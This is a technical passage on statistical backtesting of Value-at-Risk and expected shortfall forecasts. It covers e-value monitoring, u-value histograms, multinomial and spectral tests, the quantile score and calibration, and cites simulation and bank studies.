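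An ordinary test's false rejection rate rises when the test is repeated as data accumulate. Someone who runs a 5% test at the end of each of five years, each time on all the data so far, has about a 14% chance of rejecting a correct model at least once. With ten tests the chance is about 19%, and it keeps rising as more are added.

Wang, Wang and Ziegel (2022) solve this problem with e-values in *E-backtesting*. An e-value is the payoff of a bet against the forecaster, with an expected value of at most 1 if the forecasts are adequate. For a 5% VaR, a one-unit bet on a breach pays 20 if a breach occurs and nothing otherwise. If the breach probability is at most 5%, the expected payoff is at most 1.

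The tester starts with capital M₀ = 1 and stakes a fraction λ_t of it each day, having chosen λ_t before seeing the loss:

M_t = M_(t−1) × (1 − λ_t + 20λ_t I_t).

If the forecasts are adequate, no betting strategy can make this capital grow on average. Ville's inequality (1939) also implies that the probability of M_t ever reaching 1/α is then at most α. A supervisor can therefore check M_t every day and reject the forecaster when it reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm however long the monitoring lasts.

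The test's power depends on the size of the bets, λ. If the true breach probability is π, the capital grows fastest with λ = (π − 0.05)/0.95. For the constant VaR in turbulent markets, this λ is 0.048, so the capital is multiplied by 1.91 after a breach and by 0.952 after a day without one. It grows by about 1.7% a day on average and reaches 20 after roughly 170 days.

A tester who had made the same bets during the 500 calm days beforehand would have less than a billionth of the initial capital left and no realistic chance of reaching 20 in the turbulent half. A bank could exploit this by reporting a VaR that is too high for a while and then one that is too low. Wang and colleagues address this by choosing each bet from recent data, for example the last 250 or 500 days. For VaR, one of their methods amounts to replacing π with the breach rate in this window and betting nothing while that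 rate is below 5%. Another uses how often past losses would have exceeded today's VaR, which helps if the forecast suddenly drops. They recommend splitting the initial capital equally between the two methods.

With the breach-rate method and a 250-day window, betting would start about 130 days after the market became turbulent, because the window takes time to fill with new data. The capital would reach 20 after about 340 days, if we ignore noise in the estimated breach rate.

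Wang and colleagues tested their procedure on 1,000 simulated series of 500 days each. The returns came from a GARCH process with skewed, fat-tailed shocks. The forecasters used the right kind of volatility model but sometimes assumed the wrong distribution for the shocks. The table shows how often the capital reached each threshold for forecasts of the 1% VaR.

| VaR forecast | Reached 2 | Reached 5 | Reached 10 |
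|---|---|---|---|
| True VaR | 15.0% | 1.7% | 0.2% |
| True VaR reduced by 10% | 38.3% | 10.7% | 4.5% |
| Model with Student-t shocks | 86.8% | 60.9% | 40.2% |
| Model with normal shocks | 97.0% | 87.9% | 75.0% |

The false-alarm rates in the first row are far below the guaranteed limits of 50%, 20% and 10%. A test this conservative also misses many bad forecasts. When VaR was 10% too low, the test reached the threshold of 10 in only 4.5% of simulations. For supervision, Wang and colleagues suggest using 2 or 5 as an early warning. In *On E-Backtesting*, Oestmann and Dickhaus (2026) also find the usual thresholds very conservative in practice and study how much data e-backtests of expected shortfall need.

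These tests detect only underestimated risk. For VaR, the tester can make the test two-sided by adding a second bet that gains on quiet days and averaging the two capitals. Wang and colleagues' method cannot test for overestimated expected shortfall, which they attribute to expected shortfall measuring only one tail. Their test for underestimated expected shortfall also needs a VaR forecast. *E-Backtesting Expected Shortfall without Value-at-Risk Forecasts under Time-series Models* (2026) removes that requirement by calculating the capital for a range of possible VaR values and keeping the lowest.

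Ruodu Wang reports results from e-backtests of expected shortfall forecasts for daily NASDAQ returns from 2005 to 2021. Within months of the 2007–2008 crisis, the tests rejected forecasts based on historical data and forecasts from a GARCH model with normal shocks. They never rejected forecasts deliberately set 10% above those of a GARCH model with skewed, fat-tailed shocks.

A supervisor still has to decide what counts as an alarm. *Source Exclusion in Regime-Gated Forecasting* (2026) recommends fixing the threshold and counting rules before monitoring starts, then reporting false alarms per year, missed events, time in alarm and detection delay. Time in alarm matters because a test that is in alarm most of the time is not very useful, even if it detects every crisis.

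### Comparing the tests

The data requirements below are approximate and, except where the table lists a different case, are for the constant 5% VaR with long regimes and volatilities of 1% and 2%. Those for Christoffersen's test and the dynamic quantile test are based on a target of 80% power.

| Test | Detects best | Tends to miss | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kupiec test by calendar year | Errors that last a year or more | Errors that cancel within a year | A year per block to detect a doubled breach probability |
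| Kupiec test by prior volatility | Breach rates that depend on volatility | Faults unrelated to volatility | 250 days, half of them turbulent |
| Christoffersen's test | Breaches on consecutive days | Slow changes in the breach probability | 4,000 days; under 600 if ρ = 0.2 |
| Dynamic quantile test | Breaches that past breaches, the VaR or another chosen variable can predict | Patterns in variables left out of the regression | 2,000 days with four lags; 300 with a good volatility estimate |
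| Duration test | Long quiet spells between bunches of breaches | Regimes that change every few weeks | 1,000 days are ample; a year of a 1% VaR is too little |
| CUSUM test | One lasting change | Frequent changes that offset each other | 1,000 days are ample |
| Fluctuation test | A temporary failure about as long as the window | Failures much shorter than the window | Several windows' worth of days |
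| E-value monitoring | Persistent underestimation, while it is happening | Small errors, and excessive caution unless two-sided | 170 to 340 turbulent days |

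## Testing more of the distribution than the 5% quantile

All the tests so far check only one quantile, but a model with a reasonable 5% VaR can still be badly wrong about larger losses. Suppose a forecaster gets the mean and variance of tomorrow's return exactly right but assumes a normal distribution. The true distribution is a Student-t with 4 degrees of freedom and the same variance, which has more very large moves than the normal distribution and fewer moderately large ones. The last column shows how often the Kupiec test would reject each VaR over 1,000 days.

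| VaR level | True breach probability | Ratio | Expected breaches in 1,000 days, if correct | Actual average | Kupiec power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.0% | 0.8 | 50 | 40 | 33% |
| 2.5% | 2.5% | 1.0 | 25 | 25 | 4% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 1.5 | 10 | 15 | 35% |
| 0.1% | 0.6% | 6.0 | 1 | 6 | 85% |

The forecaster looks slightly too cautious at 5%, almost perfect at 2.5% and much too lax at 0.1%. When the Kupiec test rejects the 5% VaR, the reason is almost always too few breaches. Scaling down the whole forecast in response would make it even more lax in the far tail.

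### U-values

Testers can check the whole forecast distribution with u-values. A u-value is the share of the forecast distribution that lies below the realised outcome. In this section the outcome is the loss, so a u-value near 1 means a very large loss relative to the forecast, and a breach of the 5% VaR is a u-value above 0.95. If a generative model draws 1,000 possible losses and the realised loss is larger than 968 of them, the u-value is about 0.968.

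If F is the forecast distribution function and L the loss, then u = F(L), which statisticians call the probability integral transform. When the forecast is right,

P(u ≤ q) = P(L ≤ F⁻¹(q)) = q,

so u is uniform between 0 and 1, whatever the shape of F. The u-values of correct one-day forecasts are also independent, as Diebold, Gunther and Tay (1998), in *Evaluating Density Forecasts with Applications to Financial Risk Management*, show. Given everything known the day before, today's u-value is uniform, so past u-values cannot help to predict it. This holds even if volatility changes every day.

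With a finite number of samples, N, the share of samples below the loss is not quite uniform. The tester can correct this by using u = (j + V)/(N + 1), where j is the number of samples below the loss and V is a random number between 0 and 1. The correction matters most when the loss exceeds every sample, because the uncorrected share is then exactly 1, and tests that convert u-values to normal variables would turn it into infinity. With 1,000 samples a day, even a perfect model has a 22% chance of at least one such day in 250.

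### Reading the histogram

The expected height of a histogram of u-values at any point is the true density divided by the forecast density at the corresponding loss. The common shapes follow from this:

- A U shape means that the forecasts are too narrow, so too many outcomes land in both tails.
- A hump in the middle means that they are too wide.
- A tilt towards 1 means that losses tend to be larger than forecast.

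A histogram can combine these shapes. Diebold and colleagues applied a standard normal forecast to simulated returns with fat tails and changing volatility, and got a "butterfly" histogram, with a bump in the middle and a wing on each side.

Bar width affects what the tester sees. In the Student-t example, a histogram with 20 bars has outermost bars at 81% of the expected height, which suggests that the forecasts are cautious in the tails. With 100 bars, the outermost ones reach 151%. But the expected count in each bar is then only ten u-values in 1,000 days, so random variation could easily hide the difference between ten and fifteen.

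The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does not require a choice of bars. It finds the largest gap between the share of u-values below q and q itself, over all values of q, and rejects at the 5% level if the gap exceeds about 1.36/√T. For 250 days that is 8.6 percentage points. A model with no breaches of its 5% VaR has a gap of five points at 0.95, which is too small to cause a rejection. Too many breaches would make the gap there large enough only if the breach rate were above 13.6%, whereas the Kupiec test rejects from 8%.

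The weakness comes from using the same cut-off everywhere. The share of u-values below 0.5 varies by chance five times as much as the share below 0.99, so a cut-off wide enough for the middle is far too wide for the tail. In the Student-t example, the largest gap is 5.3 points, near the quartiles. With enough data the test would reject the model, but mainly for its errors about ordinary days. Diebold and colleagues call such tests "not constructive" because a rejection doesn't show its cause. The near-zero p-values in the Wells Fargo study don't show the cause either.

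### Pooled u-values can cancel too

A histogram can be flat even when the forecasts were wrong in individual periods. In the earlier example, the market has daily volatilities of 1% and 2%, and a forecaster reports the correct average distribution every day. The share of u-values between 0.25 and 0.75 is 64% on calm days, which produces a hump, and 36% on turbulent days, which produces a U shape. Together, the calm and turbulent days give a flat histogram with 50% of the u-values in that range.

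Diebold and colleagues demonstrated this with 8,000 simulated days of GARCH returns. They estimated one unchanging distribution from the first 4,000 days and used it to forecast the rest. The histogram of the u-values was "almost perfect", but their squared deviations from the mean were strongly autocorrelated because the forecasts ignored changes in volatility.

The squares matter because the u-values themselves may show no pattern. In a turbulent month they jump between values near 0 and near 1, which average out. *Spectral backtests of forecast distributions with application to risk management* (Gordy and McNeil, 2019) uses |2u − 1| for the same purpose. This measure is near 1 after a large move in either direction and near 0 after a small one, so a run of high values suggests that the forecast is too narrow for current conditions.

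O'Brien and Szerszen studied VaR forecasts from five large American banks. Tests rejected all five banks' forecasts as too cautious in 2001–2006 and 2010–2014, and as too lax in 2007–2009. Pooling those years would have let the errors offset each other.

### Counting breaches at several levels

Kratz, Lok and McNeil (2016), in *Multinomial VaR Backtests*, propose a test that extends further into the tail but is almost as simple as a breach count. The four-level version uses the 2.5%, 1.875%, 1.25% and 0.625% VaR. The tester counts the days on which the loss breaches none, one, two, three or all four of these levels. The table applies this test to 1,000 days of the Student-t example.

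| Where the loss falls | Expected days, correct forecast | Expected days, normal forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Between the 2.5% and 1.875% VaR | 6.25 | 4.0 |
| Between the 1.875% and 1.25% VaR | 6.25 | 4.2 |
| Between the 1.25% and 0.625% VaR | 6.25 | 4.8 |
| Beyond the 0.625% VaR | 6.25 | 12.1 |
| All breaches of the 2.5% VaR | 25 | 25.1 |

The total hides the fault, but the groups show it. Pearson's statistic measures the differences:

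S = Σ (O_j − T p_j)² / (T p_j),

where O_j is the number of days in group j and p_j its stated probability. The sum includes the days without a breach. With four VaR levels, the cut-off is 9.49. The Nass test rescales the same statistic to make it more accurate when the expected counts are small.

A likelihood-ratio test instead fits a curve with two parameters to the groups. If α_j is one minus the VaR level, the curve puts the true probability of a loss below that VaR at

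θ_j = Φ((Φ⁻¹(α_j) − μ)/σ).

Correct forecasts have μ = 0 and σ = 1, and the likelihood-ratio test checks whether other values fit much better. Its cut-off is 5.99. Suppose the four tail groups contain 4, 4, 5 and 12 days, close to the averages in the table. The model passes Pearson's test, with a statistic of 7.2, but fails the likelihood-ratio test, with a statistic slightly above 6.2. The likelihood-ratio test is more sensitive here because it tests for a smooth change in the tail, while Pearson's test allows for any pattern in the four groups.

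Kratz and colleagues measured size (the rate of false alarms) and power with 10,000 simulated records per case. The forecaster always assumed a normal distribution with the right variance. The table compares their tests with a one-sided test that counts 1% VaR breaches, all at the 5% significance level.

| True distribution | Days | 1% VaR count | Pearson, 4 levels | Nass, 4 levels | Likelihood ratio, 4 levels | Likelihood ratio, 8 levels |
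|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (false alarms) | 250 | 4.0% | 5.6% | 5.0% | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| Normal (false alarms) | 1,000 | 3.8% | 5.0% | 4.7% | 5.5% | 5.8% |
| Student-t, 5 degrees of freedom | 250 | 17.7% | 14.1% | 12.8% | 15.8% | 21.6% |
| Student-t, 5 degrees of freedom | 1,000 | 33.0% | 40.2% | 39.5% | 46.4% | 61.8% |
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | 250 | 13.5% | 13.7% | 12.1% | 24.4% | 35.4% |
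| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | 1,000 | 22.3% | 55.6% | 54.1% | 75.4% | 87.7% |

The gains are large with 1,000 days but modest or absent with 250. They also depend on the fault, because adding levels helps to find a wrong tail shape but hardly helps to find a VaR that is wrong at particular times. In another simulation, Kratz and colleagues generated 1,000-day records from a GARCH process with Student-t shocks. Testing eight levels instead of one raised the rejection rate from 8.2% to 71.2% for a GARCH forecaster with normal shocks, but only from 30.4% to 31.6% for a forecaster whose shocks were of the right kind but whose volatility depended only on the previous day's surprise.

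Their S&P 500 backtest, covering 10,091 days from 1976 to 2015, produced a pattern much like that in the Student-t example. They divided the tail beyond the 2.5% VaR into eight equal groups, each expected to contain about 32 days. GARCH with normal shocks had 29 days in the group nearest the centre and 107 in the outermost one.

In 1976–1979, filtered historical simulation had 15 breaches of its 1% VaR where about 10 were expected. A test of that count alone did not reject the method (p = 0.06), but the eight-level test did (p = 0.02), because 15 days fell in the two outermost groups, where about six were expected. The study ran 40 such tests on four-year periods, so one p-value of 0.02 is weak evidence by itself.

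### Choosing how to weight the tail

Gordy and McNeil put these tests into a more general family. The tester chooses a kernel, a set of weights on the probability levels, and gives each day a score W_t equal to the total weight at or below its u-value. The test compares the average score with its expected value μ_W under correct forecasts:

Z = √T (average of W_t − μ_W)/σ_W,

where σ_W is the standard deviation of one day's score. At the 5% significance level, the test rejects if Z is beyond ±1.96.

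If all the weight is at 0.95, W_t is 1 for a breach of the 5% VaR and 0 otherwise. The test then uses only Kupiec's breach count, though with a slightly different statistic. If the weight is spread evenly from 0.95 to 0.995, W_t is 0.4 for a u-value of 0.968 and 1 for any u-value above 0.995. Its expected value is then 0.0275 and its standard deviation is 0.139.

A test that averages over quantile levels can miss errors that cancel between levels, just as the overall breach rate can miss errors that cancel between periods. Gordy and McNeil simulated 750-day records in which the forecaster assumed normal losses but the true losses followed a Student-t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom. A test that weighted levels from 0.985 to 0.995 evenly had a power of 33.8%. Starting the range at 0.95 instead reduced the power to 6.4%, barely above the false-alarm rate, because too few moderate losses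 offset too many extreme ones. A test that combines two sets of weights, called kernels, can detect that the errors change sign between levels. One such test had a power of 44.7% on the narrow range and 57.5% on the wide one.

This happens with real forecasts too. Since 2013, American banks have had to report u-values to their regulators, and Gordy and McNeil tested ten bank portfolios from 2014–2016. One had 30 breaches of its 5% VaR in 748 usable days, a rate of 4.0%, so it would pass the Kupiec test with LR = 1.6. But its losses exceeded the 0.5% VaR on 1.1% of days, and both rates match those in the Student-t example. The test with even weights on the wide range gave a p-value of 0.84, while Pearson's test with three levels gave 0.005.

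The result depended on the kernel for six of the ten portfolios. Gordy and McNeil therefore recommend choosing weights based on which losses matter to the user, not simply to maximise power. The tester should choose them before seeing the results, as with sub-periods.

The same family includes tests of timing, which add earlier u-values to a regression like the one in the dynamic quantile test. In simulations where the overall distribution was right but the forecasts ignored volatility, the version without earlier u-values rejected the forecasts in 10.8% of 750-day records. Adding the fourth power of |2u − 1| from the previous four days raised this to 32.6%, with a false-alarm rate of 6.7%. Past breaches of a 1% VaR are much rarer than u-values, and the usual regression could not be calculated for one bank portfolio that had no breaches.

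### Backtesting expected shortfall

U-values also don't measure the size of a loss in money. If a loss is larger than all of a model's sampled losses, its u-value is practically the same whether it exceeds the largest of them by $1,000 or $10 million. Expected shortfall depends on size. In the Student-t example, with a standard deviation of 1%, the normal forecast gets the 2.5% VaR almost exactly right but puts the 2.5% expected shortfall at 2.34%, when the true figure is 2.82%.

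With 1,000 generated losses, the forecast of the 2.5% expected shortfall is the average of the worst 25. Acerbi and Szekely (2014), in *Backtesting Expected Shortfall*, propose three tests of such forecasts. Two of them use the ratio of each breaching loss to that day's forecast expected shortfall, ES_t:

Z₁ = 1 − (1/x) Σ I_t L_t/ES_t,

Z₂ = 1 − (1/(Tp)) Σ I_t L_t/ES_t.

Here x is the actual number of breaches and Tp the expected number. Both statistics average zero if the forecasts are right and less than zero if they understate the risk. Z₁ measures only the size of the breaching losses, so the tester has to check their number separately. Z₂ combines size and number. Z₃ uses the u-values of the whole backtest to estimate expected shortfall under each day's forecast distribution, then compares the estimates with what uniform u-values would give.

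The table shows their power over 250 days at a significance level of about 4%. The forecaster assumes a nearly normal distribution, and the true distribution in the last two rows is a Student-t with 3 degrees of freedom.

| Fault | Z₁ | Z₂ | Z₃ | 1% VaR count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True losses 13.7% larger at every level | – | 47.1% | 39.0% | 38.8% |
| Fatter tail, same variance | – | 12.3% | 49.1% | 12.0% |
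| Fatter tail, 2.5% VaR correct | 70.3% | 19.6% | 59.8% | 20.7% |

Z₂ detects fat tails poorly because it depends mainly on the number of breaches. Acerbi and Szekely found that a fixed cut-off of about −0.7 works for a 5% significance level, whatever the model. Over 250 days, 11 breaches of average size are enough to cross it, against an expected 6.25. If the number of breaches matches the forecast, the average breaching loss has to be 1.7 times the forecast expected shortfall to reach the cut-off. In the Student-t example it is only about 1.2 times.

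The p-values for Z₁ and Z₃ have to be simulated, which is easy with a generative model if the tester has saved its samples. The tester draws artificial losses from each day's saved samples, calculates the statistic and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of simulated statistics that are lower than the one calculated from the real losses.

An error in the VaR can also distort a test of expected shortfall. If the VaR is too low, Z₁ includes moderate losses that should not count, which lowers the average and can hide an understated expected shortfall. Acerbi and Szekely, in *The minimally biased backtest for ES*, accept that no test avoids this sensitivity completely, but introduce one that keeps it small and makes any resulting error conservative.

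Other tests use regression. *Regression Based Expected Shortfall Backtesting* (2018) introduces three tests that had more power than four competitors in six simulated settings, at almost all false-alarm rates. *Backtesting High-Dimensional Expected Shortfall* (2026) proposes tests that can detect errors in an expected shortfall forecast even when the VaR forecast is correct. Their power depends on choosing a variable related to the error, much as a spectral test's power depends on its kernel.

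### Scoring VaR and expected shortfall together

A score for a forecast should be lowest on average when the forecaster reports the truth. VaR has such a score, but expected shortfall alone does not, which led some researchers to conclude that nobody could backtest it. Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting (2015), in *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk*, show how to score the two together. One version of their score for a single day is

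S = (I − p)(L − VaR) + e^(−ES) [I(L − VaR)/p + VaR − ES − 1].

The part before the plus sign is the quantile score for the VaR. The part after it depends on how far the loss exceeds the VaR. If the VaR is right, the average of this second part is lowest when the forecast expected shortfall equals the true one.

The tester compares a bank's model with a standard one by dividing the difference in their average scores by its standard error. Fissler and colleagues suggest that regulators could require the bank to show that its model is better, so that the regulator doesn't have to show that it is worse. Acerbi and Szekely object that such scores select between models but do not validate one, and that a regulator needs an absolute standard. Fissler and colleagues reply that a model can fail an absolute test and still be better than the standard method that would replace it. Choosing between models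 and validating one are different decisions, and a bank with only one usable model still needs an absolute test.

### Few observations in the far tail

The Kupiec test has 85% power for the 0.1% VaR in the Student-t example only because the true breach probability is six times the stated one, so the example doesn't show that extreme levels are the best place to test. If the true probability were twice the stated one, the power over 1,000 days would be about 14%, whereas the test would almost always detect a doubling for the 5% VaR. The verdict can also depend on a single day, since the 0.1% VaR passes with three breaches and fails with four. Gordy and McNeil give a similar warning about kernels that put most of their weight on extreme losses.

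Pooling several levels recovers some of the lost power because moderate breaches also provide evidence about the shape of the tail, but it cannot replace a longer record. Even with eight levels, Kratz and colleagues detected the Student-t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom in only 21.6% of 250-day backtests.

Expected shortfall involves a similar trade-off. Oestmann and Dickhaus find that e-backtests generally need much less data for 5% expected shortfall than for 1%, but they need more when a forecaster has the right variance and wrongly assumes normal losses. If losses actually follow a Student-t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, the true 5% expected shortfall is only about 8.65% above the forecast, so the extra breaches at that level do not make up for the smaller error.

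## Telling skill from a correct average

A forecaster who never looks at the market could draw a random number each morning and use it to choose the VaR for a $100 million portfolio of shares. On 95% of days the announced VaR is $100 million, the portfolio's whole value, so no loss can exceed it. On the other 5% it is minus $100 million, so the day counts as a breach unless the portfolio at least doubles in value.

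The breaches are independent and each day's breach probability is exactly 5%, so the sequence of ones and zeros has the same distribution as a perfect forecaster's. The Kupiec test, Christoffersen's test and the duration tests will each pass it about 95% of the time. Splitting the record by calendar year or recent volatility doesn't help, because the draws don't depend on dates or markets.

In *CAViaR*, Engle and Manganelli (2004) give the example of a VaR that is a large constant with a random sign, and describe it as an extreme case of measurement error. The sampling noise in a generative model's VaR has the same effect on a smaller scale.

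Engle and Manganelli's dynamic quantile test detects the random forecaster because its regression can include the VaR forecast, which here predicts every breach without error. The test statistic then roughly equals the number of trading days, which is about 250 after a year, compared with a cut-off of 12.59.

A forecaster can also reach the right breach rate mechanically. One of Engle and Manganelli's models raises the VaR after each breach and lowers it slightly on every other day. In its simplest form, with a step size k,

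VaR_(t+1) = VaR_t + k(I_t − p).

Adding up these changes over T days with x breaches gives

x/T − p = (VaR_(T+1) − VaR_1)/(kT).

As long as the VaR stays within a fixed range, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero, whatever the market does. If k is 0.4 percentage points and a 5% VaR goes from 1.5% to 2.5% over 500 days, the breach rate has to be 5.5%. The rule uses returns only to check whether they caused a breach.

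Engle and Manganelli tried a smoothed version on the S&P 500, with the 500 days up to April 1999 as the test period. Its 1% VaR had six breaches, one more than expected, but the dynamic quantile test rejected it with a p-value of 0.0035. Two of their other models had 28 and 29 breaches of the 5% VaR where 25 were expected, and the test also rejected both, with p-values of 0.0005 or less.

### Three standards of calibration

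A VaR forecast can be correct in three increasingly demanding senses:

- **Unconditional coverage:** the forecast is correct on average, so P(I_t = 1) = p.
- **Auto-calibration:** the forecast is correct given its own value, so P(I_t = 1 | VaR_t) = p for every value that VaR_t takes.
- **Conditional coverage:** the forecast is correct given everything known the day before, so P(I_t = 1 | F_(t−1)) = p, where F_(t−1) stands for that information.

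Nolde and Ziegel (2016), in *Elicitability and backtesting*, call forecasts with unconditional coverage "calibrated on average" and those with conditional coverage "conditionally calibrated".

Conditional coverage implies auto-calibration because the VaR forecast is part of what was known the day before. If the breach probability is 5% in every situation, it is also 5% on average over the situations in which the VaR is, say, $2 million. Averaging over all values of the VaR then gives unconditional coverage.

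Neither implication holds in reverse. The random forecaster has unconditional coverage but not auto-calibration, since the breach probability given the forecast is either zero or one. The constant VaR of 2.615% from the example with two volatilities is auto-calibrated because it takes only one value, and losses exceed that value on 5% of days. But it lacks conditional coverage because its breach probability is much lower on calm days than on turbulent ones.

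Whether a forecast has conditional coverage also depends on what information is taken as known. In a simulation by Fissler and colleagues, each day's return is normally distributed around a mean that changes randomly from day to day. An informed forecaster knows the day's mean, while an uninformed one knows only the long-run distribution of returns. The uninformed forecaster's VaR is constant, but past returns don't help predict its breaches, because each day's mean is independent of the earlier ones. This VaR therefore has conditional coverage given past returns, but not given the day's mean.

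No test can check every piece of information, and adding variables can make a test less reliable. When Nolde and Ziegel included past breaches in a two-sided test of 1% VaR forecasts, the test rejected every forecaster in their simulation, even the one using the true VaR. They suspect the test statistic converges slowly to its large-sample distribution.

The three standards have a close parallel in forecasts of rain. Suppose it rains on 30% of days.

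- One forecaster picks at random, announcing a 10% chance of rain on two-thirds of days and 70% on the rest. The average forecast is 30%, which is correct, but it rains on 30% of both groups of days.
- Another announces 30% every day. It does rain on 30% of those days, so the forecast is auto-calibrated, but it is no help in deciding when to carry an umbrella.
- A third also announces 10% or 70%, and it rains on 10% and 70% of those days respectively. This forecaster can tell wet days from dry ones, though someone with a better weather model might do so more precisely.

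Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, in *Verifying probabilistic forecasts*, call a method calibrated if events given a probability p occur with relative frequency p. They call it sharp if its prediction intervals are shorter on average than those of a naive forecast, such as one based on the long-run climate. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, argue that a forecaster should aim for the sharpest forecasts that are still calibrated. The calibration requirement matters because anyone can make a forecast sharper by claiming more certainty. Gneiting and colleagues define calibration as a joint property of the forecasts and the events, so checking it requires both.

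### The quantile score

A single score can reward both qualities, as Gneiting and Katzfuss (2014), in *Probabilistic Forecasting*, explain. For VaR, the standard choice is the quantile score. If the forecast is v and the loss is L, the score is

S(v, L) = p(v − L) if L ≤ v, and (1 − p)(L − v) if L > v.

Lower scores are better. For a 5% VaR, each dollar by which the VaR exceeds the loss adds 0.05 to the score, and each dollar by which the loss exceeds the VaR adds 0.95. A very high VaR therefore scores poorly even though it avoids breaches.

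The true quantile minimises the expected score. To see why, raise v by a tiny amount δ. If the loss is below v, the score rises by pδ. If the loss is above v, the score falls by (1 − p)δ. Writing q for the breach probability P(L > v), the expected change is

pδ(1 − q) − (1 − p)δq = (p − q)δ.

Raising the VaR lowers the expected score while q is above p and increases it once q is below p. Since q falls as v rises, the expected score is lowest where q = p, which is the definition of the VaR. By the same argument, if two forecasts are both too high or both too low, the one nearer the true VaR has the better expected score.

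The table gives expected scores for the market with daily volatilities of 1% and 2%, in percentage points of the portfolio's value.

| Forecast | Calm days | Turbulent days | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct conditional VaR | 0.103 | 0.206 | 0.155 |
| Constant VaR | 0.132 | 0.220 | 0.176 |

Losses exceed each forecast on 5% of days, but the constant VaR's score is 14% worse. The random forecaster also has a 5% breach rate, but its average score is 9.5, about sixty times that of the correct VaR.

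Replacing v and L in the score with G(v) and G(L), for any strictly increasing function G, keeps its minimum at the true quantile. Nolde and Ziegel compare the standard score with a logarithmic version, in which the comparison between two VaR forecasts depends only on their ratio. This gives less weight to turbulent periods, when both forecasts and losses are large. The choice of G can change the ranking of imperfect models, so the tester should fix G in advance.

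### Comparing two forecasters

A difference in average scores can be due to chance. The Diebold–Mariano test, which Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995, checks this. Let d_t be forecaster A's score on day t minus forecaster B's, and let d̄ be its average over T days. The test statistic is

DM = √T d̄/σ̂,

where σ̂² estimates the long-run variance of d_t, allowing for correlation between days. If the two forecasters are equally good, DM is approximately standard normal in large samples, so values beyond ±1.96 are significant at the 5% level.

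The loss difference d_t between the constant and conditional VaR has a mean of 0.0215 and a standard deviation of about 0.138. Under the large-sample approximation, the Diebold–Mariano test would detect this difference with 80% power in about 320 days. Christoffersen's test needs about 4,000 days to reject the same constant VaR, and the Kupiec test's power does not improve with more data. However, both of these tests need only the constant VaR's own record, while the Diebold–Mariano test also needs a better forecast for comparison.

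Fissler and colleagues use such comparisons to sort banks' models into three zones. A model is green if significantly better than a standard model, red if significantly worse and yellow otherwise. In 10,000 simulated backtests of 250 days, their comparison of 1% VaR forecasts put the informed forecaster in the green zone 88% of the time, with the uninformed one as the standard. Swapping the roles only changes the sign of the score difference, so the uninformed forecaster should then be in the red zone equally often. The Basel traffic light can't separate the two, because both have independent breaches with a probability of 1% and would be green about 89% of the time.

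In Nolde and Ziegel's simulation, breach rates ranked good models poorly. They generated returns from a GARCH process with skewed, fat-tailed shocks and compared ten forecasters over 5,000 days. The true 5% VaR happened to have a breach rate of 4.7%, and seven of the nine estimated models had rates closer to 5%, but the true VaR had the best quantile score.

One version of filtered historical simulation had a breach rate of 5.0% but ranked seventh, because it wrongly assumed normal shocks when estimating volatility. A test of its breach rate alone gave a p-value of 0.95. Adding the VaR forecast to the test lowered the p-value to 0.042.

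But the score differences were small. This version's score was less than 1% worse than the true VaR's, and Nolde and Ziegel found that rankings needed at least 1,000 test days to become reasonably stable.

### Splitting the score into three parts

A poor score can mean that a forecast is at the wrong level or that it contains little information about risk. Dimitriadis and Puke separate the two by recalibrating the forecast. They look for the numbers a and b that give a + b × VaR_t the lowest average score over the test period, and also find the best constant forecast. Then

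score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

Miscalibration is how much recalibrating the forecast improves its score. Discrimination is how much better the recalibrated forecast scores than the best constant forecast, so higher values are better. Uncertainty is the score of the best constant forecast, which is the same for every forecaster.

The table applies this to the market with two volatilities, where uncertainty is 0.1762. It adds a forecaster who tracks volatility perfectly but always reports a VaR 10% too low.

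| Forecaster | Breach rate | Score | Miscalibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 5% | 9.5000 | 9.3238 | 0 |
| Constant VaR | 5% | 0.1762 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct conditional VaR | 5% | 0.1547 | 0 | 0.0215 |
| Conditional VaR, 10% too low | 6.9% | 0.1570 | 0.0023 | 0.0215 |

The VaR that is 10% too low scores much better than the constant one. Yet over 1,000 days the Kupiec test would reject the low VaR about 73% of the time and the constant VaR only about 5% of the time. The low VaR is also easier to fix, since dividing every forecast by 0.9 makes it perfect, while no rescaling can make a constant VaR respond to volatility.

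Dimitriadis and Puke found a similar pattern in their 1% VaR forecasts for S&P 500 futures. The HAR model in the table forecasts volatility from intraday price movements, averaged over the past day, week and month.

| Model | Breach rate | Score | Miscalibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical simulation | 1.3% | 5.114 | 0.077 | 0.543 |
| GARCH | 1.8% | 4.089 | 0.148 | 1.638 |
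| HAR | 2.3% | 4.018 | 0.270 | 1.831 |

Historical simulation was the best calibrated but had by far the least discrimination. HAR scored best, significantly better than historical simulation but not significantly better than GARCH.

At the 5% level, historical simulation had a breach rate of 5.2% and passed the Kupiec test with a p-value of 0.70. It failed a test of auto-calibration (p = 0.013), which GARCH and HAR passed.

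Researchers have long split scores in this way, but they had no formal tests for whether two forecasters' components differed until Dimitriadis and Puke provided them. These tests can be more sensitive than a Diebold–Mariano test when only one component differs, because noise in the other component can hide the difference. In two surveys of expected US inflation over 154 quarters, the overall scores of professional forecasters and consumers did not differ significantly (p = 0.28), but the professionals had significantly better discrimination (p = 0.037).

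### Why a regulator may still count breaches

A score can rank forecasters, but no fixed value separates good forecasters from bad ones. A perfect forecaster averages 0.103 in the calm market and 0.206 in the turbulent one, so an average of 0.15 would be poor in the calm market but better than any forecaster could expect in the turbulent one.

An average score can also hide a bad period. No forecast has a better expected score than the true VaR on any day, so a model's errors relative to the true VaR add up across periods instead of cancelling. But the true VaR is known only in simulations, and analysts usually compare two imperfect models. If one is better in calm markets and the other in crises, their average scores can be equal.

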